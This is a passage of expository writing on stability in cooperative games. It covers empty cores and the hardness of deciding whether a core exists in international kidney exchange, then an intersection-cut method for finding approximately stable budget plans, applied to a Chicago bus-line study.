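The core can be empty if countries have more patients. *Complexity of the NTU International Matching Game* (Király and Mészáros-Karkus, 2019) gives an example by Zsuzsanna Jankó with three countries of seven patients each. The 21 patients are divided into three groups of five and two groups of three, and two patients can swap only if they are in the same group. Each group of three has one patient from each country. Each group of five has one patient from one country and two from each of the others, and the country with only one patient is different in each group.

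Every group has an odd number of patients, so at least one patient in each is left without a kidney, and at most 16 patients can get one. If a stable plan existed, there would be a stable plan that gives 16 patients a kidney, because we can always extend a smaller plan without dropping anyone. A country can get 4 kidneys on its own, so it would block any plan that gave it fewer.

Two countries on their own can get either 6 kidneys each or 5 for one and 7 for the other. Under a plan for 16 patients, the two countries with the fewest kidneys have at most 10 between them. If they have 5 each, they can leave and get 6 each. Otherwise one has 4 and the other at most 6, so they can leave and get 5 and 7 respectively.

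Király and Mészáros-Karkus prove that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard even if no country has more than seven patients. For the strong core, where a coalition can block if one member gains and none loses, Csáji and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with three patients per country but solvable in polynomial time with two, a case the 2019 report had left open. The version with money also becomes hard at three patients per country.

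These hardness results require many countries. If the number of countries is fixed, we can find a core outcome in polynomial time, however many patients they have. Whether a plan is stable depends only on how many patients from each country get a kidney. With three countries of 100 patients each, there are about a million combinations of these numbers and only seven coalitions. For each combination, a matching algorithm can test whether it is feasible and whether any coalition blocks it.

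If the core is non-empty, it contains a plan with as many transplants as possible, so requiring stability does not lower the maximum number of transplants. Csáji and colleagues cite simulations by Collette that always found a core outcome in realistic markets, and conclude that empty cores arise only in special constructions. The simulations support this for the simulated markets, but they do not prove that real exchanges always have a core outcome.

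### Cutting away blocked plans

A public planner usually wants the stable plan that best meets some goal. For linear production games without transfers, Martínez Mori and Toriello start with the plan that best meets the goal, whether or not it is stable. If the best-objection program finds a coalition that blocks it, they remove the plan and some of the plans around it, then repeat the process with the best remaining plan.

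The best plan for a linear objective lies at a corner of the set of remaining plans. If S blocks this plan, we follow each edge from the corner until S no longer blocks. A straight cut through the points we reach, called an intersection cut, removes the corner. Since V(S) is convex, S blocks every plan that the cut removes, so none of them is in the core.

In the example with three bus riders, suppose the goal is to help the worst-off rider. The best plan spends all the money on line A and gives everyone 3, but riders 2 and 3 could get 6 each on their own. We can move away from this plan by transferring money to line B, which gets riders 2 and 3 to 6 once B has 4.5 buses an hour, or by leaving some of line A's money unspent, which never gets them to 6. The cut therefore requires at least 4.5 buses an hour on B.

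The best remaining plan runs 1.5 buses an hour on A and 4.5 on B. Its payoffs, (1.5, 6, 6), are in the core, so one cut is enough here, but the worst-off rider gets half as much as before.

In larger games, each cut may remove less than the one before, and the method might never reach a core vector. Martínez Mori and Toriello therefore choose a small tolerance δ and stop when no coalition can give every member a gain of more than δ. For any positive δ, the method stops after finitely many cuts. The resulting plan is only approximately stable, since some coalitions may still be able to make small gains.

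### The Chicago bus study

Martínez Mori and Toriello tried the method on bus service in the Chicago area, with 499 lines and 1,430 riders who each pay $1. To represent the riders, they sampled ride-hailing trips made on 1 July 2024. A line has its full value for a rider if it stops within 400 metres of both ends of the trip. The value falls with distance, reaching zero at 1,600 metres. The planner decides how to divide the $1,430 among the lines.

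They ran 100 rounds for each of two goals. When the goal was to help the worst-off rider, the first plan ran frequent buses on some long suburban lines. The final plan moved service to areas where many riders could use the same lines, mostly in and around downtown. Many riders gained, especially those already above the median, but the pressure to keep groups from leaving made the worst-off rider worse off.

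When the goal was to maximise the riders' total utility, the first plan spent most of the money on a few lines that a small number of riders valued highly, and most riders got little or no service. After 100 rounds, this small group had lost a lot, and total utility was lower. The first plan was so extreme partly because, in the model, an extra bus is worth as much to a rider who already has frequent service as to one who has none.

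Neither final plan was in the core, since the software was still finding coalitions that could roughly double every member's payoff. The new cuts were almost parallel to earlier ones, which made the calculations numerically unstable and slowed progress. The changes in riders' payoffs therefore show the effect of removing many objections but not all of them, and a plan in the core might distribute service differently.
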